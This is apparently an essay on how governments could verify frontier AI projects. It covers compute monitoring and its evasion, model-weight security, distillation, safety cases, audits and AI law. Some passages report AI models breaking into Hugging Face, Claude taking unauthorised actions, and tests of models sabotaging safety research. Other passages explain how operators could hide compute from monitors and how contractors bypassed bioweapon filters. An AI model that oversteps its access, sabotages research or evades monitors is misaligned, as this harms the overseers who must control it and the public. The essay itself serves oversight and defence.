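A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips in constant communication, so the traffic contains much evidence about the work. Trusted computers would compare this traffic with the declared workload. Both governments could examine the taps before installing them, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

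Some designers also want hardware that can prevent violations. Hardware-enabled guarantees are mechanisms in a chip, or in a sealed unit beside it, that would show that the chip is following agreed rules or stop it from breaking them. A government might value prevention more than detection, especially where it would have no time to respond after training. But whoever controlled the rules could also disable another country's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

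Analogue sensors, such as power meters, measure physical signs of computation from outside the chip. The verifier uses them to estimate the chips' total work, then compares that with what the project declared. Sensors are easier to trust than on-chip records because the project doesn't control them, but it is difficult to convert a power reading into an amount of computation.

Only the layers that rely on people could provide much assurance soon. Baker and colleagues think projects will probably be able to evade the equipment until researchers have made substantial progress and others have tried hard to break it.

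### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier can test a project's account of a training run by repeating parts of it:

1. During training, the project saves the model weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but the project cannot change them later without the verifier noticing.
2. After training, the verifier chooses some of the intervals at random.
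3. The project loads the starting weights, data and code for those intervals onto a computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

If the run has 100,000 intervals and the project has falsified 1% of them, repeating 300 gives the verifier about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval, using 0.3% of the original computation. The verifier has to allow for small differences when comparing results, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The verifier also has to make sure that the project has not designed its data or code so that a false account can be reproduced.

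A successful repetition confirms the work that the project declared, but it does not show that the chips did nothing else. Sensors are meant to detect that extra work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested on Nvidia A100 chips how much undeclared computing a power meter could miss. With the meter alone, an uncooperative operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's normal capacity, because the energy used by each operation varies and the meter records only the total. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under matching conditions, and the operator accepted the strictest limits the researchers considered, the most that could stay hidden fell to about 6%.

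In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 16 months. A government that needs to rule out a faster secret run might accept that, but it would still need other evidence about a slow one.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

Repeating sensitive work requires a computer that neither side can rig or use to spy. Harack and colleagues propose building a mutually verified data centre for this and installing special-purpose verification hardware in the projects' ordinary data centres. Both sides would have to check the building, the chips and the code to their own satisfaction.

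Suppose the United States and China had such an arrangement. Verification hardware in an American data centre would record evidence about the work done there, and an encrypted sample would go to the joint centre. Chinese officials would receive only a short answer, such as whether the sample matched the declaration. This would tell them whether the project was keeping the agreement, but not how to build its model. Baker and colleagues describe trusted clusters that similarly can take in a lot of information but release very little.

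This is the most promising answer to the transparency-security trade-off, because it limits what leaves the room without limiting what the verifier may test. Its weakness is that it depends so much on one place, the joint centre. The centre would handle samples from some of the world's most valuable models, so protecting model weights would be at least as important there as inside the project. It would also receive nothing from a cluster without verification hardware, so the list of chips still has to be complete. And American and Chinese engineers would have to agree that they understood the same chips well enough to trust them.

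Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast allows for training spread across many sites, fast progress in algorithms and secret military uses. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in mobile weapons, where inspectors could not rely on the chips being in a fixed building.

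### Detecting training from a chip's electricity supply

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Their recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, because a project that plans to cheat will not supply examples of its methods. The permitted work was idling and inference (using a finished model to answer queries). The detector flagged any electrical pattern that did not match this work.

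The study used 23.4 hours of recordings of an AI chip's electric current, including recordings of training disguised in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid training by alternating it with declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

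Catching all 188 episodes is strong evidence that the monitor can detect those disguises. If it missed 1.6% of such episodes on average, it would have had only about a 5% chance of catching all 188. But Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the monitor and changes tactics in response, as a determined state would.

The false alarms are a bigger practical problem. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms independently at the measured rate of one every 8.8 hours, a verifier would receive about 11,000 alarms an hour. The measured rate comes from a single alarm, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour. Even at the low end, inspectors could not investigate each one.

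A verifier might be able to tolerate some false alarms, because a large training run uses many chips at the same time. In a block of 1,000 chips, the measured rate gives about two false alarms a minute, while training on the whole block should set off nearly all the monitors. The verifier could therefore ignore any minute with fewer than, say, 50 alarms. This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent. If a software update changed how every chip handled inference, the whole block might raise a false alarm at once, and a study of one chip cannot show how often that would happen.

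The monitor also needs an accurate recording of permitted work to learn from. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the mistake was obvious because the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model during the recording session, because the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The verifier would therefore have to supervise that session closely.

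A power meter for the whole building would be simpler than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training, in which chips alternate between heavy computing and exchanging data about once a second. Their method caught at least 87% of training runs within a day, even against the most effective disguise they tried, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

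These sensors can show that training is happening, but not which model the project is training or whether it is dangerous. They may still reveal more than the project wants to share. Kimpson and colleagues point out that researchers have worked out the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions. So the raw recordings would have to stay somewhere both sides trust, such as the jointly verified data centre.

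### Proving which model answered

The other November result concerned inference. A government that has tested and approved a model may have no way to tell whether the company is serving that model or a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

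The company first publishes a fingerprint of one exact set of model weights. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. This short mathematical certificate lets anyone confirm that those weights produced the answer, without learning anything about the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. An ordinary processor needs about 17 seconds to check a proof.

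Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's publicly released model with 400 billion weights. One Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens (fragments of words) per second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it.

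Proving every answer would take more computing than any company would accept. But FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has answered, so an auditor could collect answers as a customer and then demand proofs for 300 of them, chosen at random. At 1,024 tokens each, a single H100 could produce all 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. If the company had used another model for 1% of its answers, the auditor would again have about a 95% chance of catching it. The limit of 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*) is a more serious restriction, because AI agents routinely work with far longer documents and conversations.

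A rival government would gain the most from a method like this. It could check the proof on its own computer, with its own software, without having to trust the company or the host's regulator. It would still have to be sure that the mathematics and software were right. Anthropic's team proved the main security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system.

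A valid proof identifies the model but does not show that it is safe, or that the company trained it as declared. The fingerprint helps a safety regulator only if independent testers examined the weights with that same fingerprint. The proof also does not show what the company's other chips are doing. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that hardware is answering users and not training new models, but while proofs remain this computationally demanding, they could cover only a small part of a large project's computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes similar proofs for steps in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Producing the proof is the demanding part there too, though faster specialised hardware might make it easier.

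### What if powerful AI needs less compute?

Checking chips is worthwhile only if dangerous AI systems need a lot of them, and that assumption is weaker than it was. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some had taken far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, quotes the figure from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. A reporting rule set at 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

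Better algorithms also make sampling harder. If a tenfold improvement lets a project train the same model with 1,000 hidden chips instead of 10,000, the hidden share of a national stock of a million chips falls from 1% to 0.1%. Inspectors then need to check about 3,000 chips instead of 300 to have the same chance of finding a hidden one.

A government could try to measure a model's ability more directly. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in response. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things,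 to solve science problems and write code. Measuring loss also requires running the model, which again raises the question of access to secrets. A joint data centre could run the test and release only the score, but nobody has built one.

The objection has several good replies. Harack and colleagues argue that AI will always need hardware and that specialised chips greatly outperform other kinds, so controls on chips should stay useful even as algorithms improve. The Anthropic figure also counts only the compute used to train each model. A project also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Baker and colleagues want verifiers to account for all large-scale use, whatever its purpose. Disclosures of how a project divides its compute, which Anthropic has begun to make, would help verifiers do this.

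Governments could also lower the threshold. If they set it at 10^25 operations, a cluster of 1,000 chips would cross it in about 290 days. The verifier would then have to visit many more data centres, some belonging to organisations with no interest in frontier AI. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid this intrusion. They admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even if somebody runs it on a much smaller scale.

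The replies are convincing about large, known projects. If a rival's chips are on a reliable list and the verifier can account for most of their computing time, the rival will struggle to hide an effort much bigger than the one it declared. The replies are less convincing about the claim that nobody has trained a model above a given level of ability, which will become harder to support as training gets cheaper. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before many others have them. If governments needed longer, they could slow chip production, which would be expensive for everyone who uses chips.

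## Is the project secure enough to keep its models from being stolen?

A government can count chips to learn who could train a frontier model, but not who can run one. Someone who steals a copy of the model weights skips the training, and nobody can take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

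### What needs protecting, and from whom

A model's weights are the easiest of a project's secrets to guard. They fill very large files (terabytes, for the leading models of 2024), and most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. If a project limits the outgoing connection from its storage to one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, compared with 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, so the project has time to notice the theft. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others expecting them to fail and to obstruct legitimate work.

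Methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, looked at the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can do with a given amount of compute. Stealing two years' worth of methods would therefore help a rival about as much as having nine times as many chips, which is roughly the American lead in compute by Parrack's estimate. The rival would still need engineers and chips to use the methods, whereas stolen weights would give it a working model almost at once.

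An attacker may want to change a model instead of copying it. A foreign intelligence service might tamper with the training data or code to weaken a model or plant a secret loyalty in it. Both RAND studies deal mainly with theft, so a project that does well on RAND's scale has not shown that its training was free of interference. A government would need separate evidence of that, such as tamper-proof records of who changed the data and code.

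The possible attackers range from amateur hackers to foreign states and include the project's own staff. Leaders and employees who misuse a model without stealing it are a separate problem. AI systems are now possible attackers too. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the July break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident". Models capable of such a break-in might, in principle, also steal their own weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more ordinary danger, in which an internal coding assistant with wide access shows employees secrets they aren't allowed to see.

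### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. The measures for each level come from interviews with about 30 experts, and each level adds to the ones below it. The table gives examples.

| Level | Attacker | Physical measures | Personnel measures | Cyber measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A commercial cloud provider's usual protection | Basic security training | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
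| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, visitor logs | Regular training and drills | Encrypted weights, on servers only; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Searches for intruders and hidden devices | A programme to detect insider threats | Software that makes copying weights difficult; several people's approval for sensitive access |
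| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | No personal devices near the weights | Occasional integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the weights are in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters | Personal protection for key staff; safeguards equivalent to those for top-secret material | A completely separate network; highly trusted suppliers |

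Up to SL2, a project mostly applies ordinary security measures thoroughly, and a dishonest employee might still steal the weights. From SL3, it has to assume that an attacker may already be inside. At SL4, it can no longer rely on software alone, so it builds the most important protections into hardware.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If four layers are independent and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 10,000. But a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server would let the attacker bypass all four.

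Even a project with a high security level can be breached. A project at SL4 can probably stop most of the standard operations of leading states, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. If it stopped 95% of these operations and faced ten a year, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would succeed that year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the highest levels ranged from a belief that SL3's measures would stop anybody to a belief that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presents its lists as guidance, not as a standard for certifying a project. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a standard for the top level, appeared in May 2026.

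### How secure are the laboratories now?

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Companies have tightened their security since then, but outsiders don't know by how much. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that this information is not public and said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 rules out.

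In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3, the third level on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The security measures it had planned for ASL-3 look much like those in RAND's SL3. Several people would have to approve access to the weights, fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and outside teams would stage break-ins.

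The two scales differ on insiders. In the same month, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed the threats ASL-3 covers to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had excluded only insiders who were both. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal them. If a government relies on a company's own scale, the company can change what that scale covers.

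Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had put ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost, but that a company acting alone might find stronger protections impossible. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many frontier developers might already have the basic measures that protect methods at the two lowest security levels, but expected the two highest to require major changes in how a company works, and perhaps government help. None of this is evidence that any laboratory could hold off a determined state.

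The public record of thefts is short. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. A case in 2026 was less serious because nobody took any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

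The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that a project is secure, because spies try to avoid detection. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has stolen a model, and that the project would have a 25% chance of discovering a theft within a year. After a year with no discovery, the government should lower its estimate only to about 16%.

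Attackers are also improving. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) emphasises that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. RAND matched its measures to what attackers could do in 2024, so a project that reached SL3 then could have since fallen below it, even if its security hasn't changed.

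### Theft and distillation

A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs its own chips and a model to train, and the result may be much less capable than the original.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, and developers everywhere use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on somebody else's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict when the aim is to build a competitor.

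RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, but guards and isolated storage do nothing to stop a paying customer from doing it. A project can instead limit how many questions each account asks and look for suspicious patterns, though a distiller may spread its questions over many accounts. It can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is particularly useful for training, but this protection can fail too. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move this reasoning between models, which might have made distillation cheaper.

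A government should ask both whether anybody has copied the weights and how much a customer can learn from the model's answers. A project with excellent security could still lose much of its lead through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on those answers. Evidence of distillation therefore does not show that the project's data centre is insecure. If a government wants to keep a capability from rivals altogether, the project may have to stop selling access to it.

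### How a government could test the claim

A claim has to be specific before anyone can test it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies, which cover much more than security, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to determine whether the company had kept them. "We protect our weights carefully" is also too vague to test, whereas an inspector can check a claim such as "Thirty people can access the weights, and each request needs two approvals."

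The most direct test is a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. At SL3, RAND recommends using an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what a disloyal employee could do. At SL4, the testers need experience of intelligence agencies and should try to extract the model weights. A government would want to choose the team and see its findings before the company can edit them.

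Passing the test still leaves a lot unknown. If 20 staged attacks all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, because an attacker that good would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The testers are also weaker than a leading state, which may have a stock of undisclosed software flaws and use methods that outsiders discover only years later. The test also cannot rule out that someone took the weights last year or that an employee will accept a bribe next month.

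Incident records help with the first of these gaps. They show how the defences worked outside announced tests, if the project reports small intrusions as well as large ones. How the project discovered an intrusion matters as much as how it responded. In the contractor case, the 90-minute response is reassuring, but a regulator would want to know why Anthropic needed a tip to find out.

Personnel vetting addresses the risk that staff will be bribed. A government can check applicants' finances, foreign ties and past conduct more thoroughly than an employer can, and repeat the checks later. For projects that want to protect their methods from states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also propose compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that irregularities come to light while the person who usually does the job is away. A regulator can ask how many people have access, who vetted them and when.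 But vetting mainly examines a person's past, and it may miss someone who acts out of conviction and whose finances look normal.

Inspectors can visit the buildings to look for hidden devices, unlogged entrances and forgotten copies of the weights, though these visits can expose secrets. The host country's intelligence agencies can investigate whether a foreign government already has the model. They may know of a theft that the company has missed, and may keep quiet about it to protect a source. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* calls for the kind of cooperation with government that banks and other critical industries have.

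An ally can rely on only some of this evidence. RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be a foreign state, and warned that a project is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services use state power against it. The host country's agencies are unlikely to certify that they have not copied a model themselves. A rival government has even less chance of testing the defences because it is the main suspect, although it too would suffer if terrorists stole the model.

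### What secrecy costs

Protecting an AI company against theft by states would change daily life there. Belfield describes government facilities where staff must be citizens, sometimes by birth, and must not have close relatives in hostile countries. Investigators ask about their debts, drug use and sex lives. They may need permission to attend a foreign conference, and they work without their phones in small, windowless rooms that he compares to shipping containers. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' top level of security for protecting methods includes on-site living quarters and forbids anyone to work on more than one of the most sensitive subjects. The second rule is especially harmful in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

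A company that did this alone would lose staff to competitors that did not. It might also break US law, which Belfield notes bars companies from discriminating against non-citizens unless the government requires it. He concludes that companies will not move to SL4 or SL5 unless the government makes them all do so and helps them. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, also argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces will not be enough, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

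Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions, because fewer people can point out mistakes. Belfield partly blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when officials feared falling behind and built more weapons. A secret AI project could misjudge a rival's progress in the same way, and cut safety tests to catch up with a competitor that was actually behind. Belfield suggests encouraging internal argument, protecting whistleblowers and giving legislators and judges real oversight. These remedies require sharing secrets with some outsiders, so a project can't fully protect itself against both leaks and mistakes.

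### Would a national project be the most secure?

Belfield ranks a national project first for security, an allied project second and a private company last. A state can impose strict vetting and isolation, which a company can't easily do. Each additional country in a project gives spies more people and institutions to approach.

Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield calls perhaps the Manhattan Project's most important spy, was a German refugee with British citizenship who joined the project with a group of British scientists. Britain had little say in the project, but admitting its scientists gave the Soviet Union one of its best sources. The security of an allied AI project would likewise depend on how well the least careful member country vets the people it sends.

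But the Soviet Union also had American spies. David Greenglass, a US soldier working as a machinist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed on secrets from his work. Restricting the project to Americans would have excluded Fuchs but not Greenglass. Even as a national project with wartime powers and extreme secrecy, it hid its work from the Soviet Union less successfully than from Congress. RAND also lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches more recently.

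Belfield is probably right to rank an unaided company last for security, at least against foreign states. But a company might do better than a careless ministry if its government vets its staff, tests its defences and shares intelligence with it. A national project would also be a more tempting target than a company. If a rival believed the project was building weapons, it might make stealing the model a top priority, and defences that would have protected a company might not be enough.

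The number of people who can reach the weights may matter more than whether the project is national or allied. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. If each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is about 3% with 30 people and about 63% with 1,000. Belfield's allied project would keep its main computers in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. If it gave 30 people from five countries access to the weights, it could well be safer than a national project that gave 1,000 Americans access. His ranking is more convincing for methods than for weights, because researchers have to know the methods they work with, and every laboratory that joins brings more people who could pass them on.

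## What evidence would show that the project's AI systems are safe?

Even if security prevents a model from being stolen, the model can still do harm while the project is using it. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been stolen. A government therefore also needs evidence of how a model behaves, and most of that evidence currently comes from tests that the developer designs, runs and reports.

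### From a planned training run to release

Before training starts, a government can ask the developer for a risk assessment. The developer should predict what the model will be able to do, based on its compute and on smaller models, and list which protections will be ready in time. The assessment is only a forecast, but it commits the developer in advance. If it sets a biology test score that would halt training, the developer can't quietly decide later that the score was acceptable.

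During training, the developer can test saved copies of the model. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which are meant to show whether it will misbehave. In a capability evaluation, a model might be asked to find a flaw in software. In the alignment evaluation described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they would sabotage safety research.

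Employees often use a model before the public does, so a government should also ask for test results from before employees got access. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published test report on Mythos Preview, the model had to go through 24 hours of alignment tests before staff could use it in tools that let it act. A day is long enough for thousands of automated tests, but not for people to study the results closely. If something goes wrong, the government can ask whether training stopped and what allowed it to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports such a pause after incidents that summer.

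Before release, the developer can submit a safety case and let outsiders test the model. A government would also want a record of the release decision, showing who made it, what evidence they had and who objected. The decision may differ between versions of a model. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. A safety claim therefore has to specify which version it covers and who can use it. Cryptographic proofs may one day confirm that the version in use is the one that was tested.

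After release, incident reports show how the model behaves outside the laboratory. They are most useful if they also record how long each problem went unnoticed and who found it.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants its employees to use a new model, M, to write code. The numbers here are invented.

The claim is that over the next year there is at most about a 1% chance that M will break into a computer outside the company while doing this work. The argument is that a break-in requires M to attempt one, the isolated network to let it out, and the monitoring system to miss it. The developer offers evidence about each:

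1. M attempted no break-ins in 30,000 realistic test tasks. If it did so once in 10,000 tasks, it would have had only about a 5% chance of such a clean record. The developer therefore takes one in 10,000 as the upper limit, which means at most 100 attempts in a million tasks a year.
2. Engineers staged attempts to get out of the network, and at most one in 1,000 succeeded.
3. A second AI system, which reviews M's actions, stopped 90% of staged break-ins in time.

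Multiplying 100 attempts by 0.001 and then by 0.1 gives 0.01 break-ins a year, or about a 1% chance of one.

The network figure is fragile because networks do not usually fail at random. If somebody left the network open for one week, M would make about two attempts in that week, and the chance of a break-in during the year would rise to about 18%. Anthropic had a failure of this kind in 2026. During a series of tests, it told Claude that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing. Inspectors can at least check a network every day.

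The first figure is the weakest, because it assumes that M behaves at work as it does in tests, which nobody can confirm before M starts work. If M attempted a break-in once in 1,000 real tasks, the chance of a successful break-in would be about 10%.

A real case is much longer. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Mythos Preview in April that describes a threat and then presents the evidence about it. The threat was that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make serious harm more likely later. Three days after the date on the report, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that the staged attacks had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. A similar correction to M's case would remove much of the support for the 90% figure.

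### What an audit lets a government conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit should cover the whole company, since an auditor who tests one model learns little about another they have never seen.

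At a minimum, auditors must be able to ask the model large numbers of questions. For greater assurance, they may need access to its internal workings, a version without safeguards, records of how the company used its compute, incident reports and notes of decisions. They should also be able to interview staff. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

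Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks; questions to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
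| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, compute records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access, extensive continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
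| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 immediately feasible and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

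A pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026) looks much like AAL-1. METR used the model through the developer API, and Anthropic supplied some further information. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. A host government could use that finding as some evidence about Mythos 5.2, but could not conclude from it that Anthropic had no more capable model.

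The host might reasonably insist on AAL-2 for a large contract. An ally would want the same level and a say in who does the auditing. A rival would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade". They concede that even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but an "audit" can be anything from a few weeks of questions to permanent inspection, so a government should ask the companies which level they mean.

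Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Independent experts are harder to find, and many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and would look for ways to stop auditors depending on the audited company for their income. If a company changes the model, its safeguards or the way it offers the model, its certificate should also lapse until auditors have reviewed the change.

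### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year. When these developers release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot stop a release under the act.

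The European Union's AI Act applies to smaller models and gives the regulator more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send the EU a report on each such model by the time they release it and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release.

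The difference in thresholds has become important. Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, so SB 53 might not require a report on each one. Anthropic did assess Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, under its own compliance framework. The act also counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

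*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be seriously harmed. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check and use to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California develop stronger evaluators, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, so it still relies more on trust than on verification.

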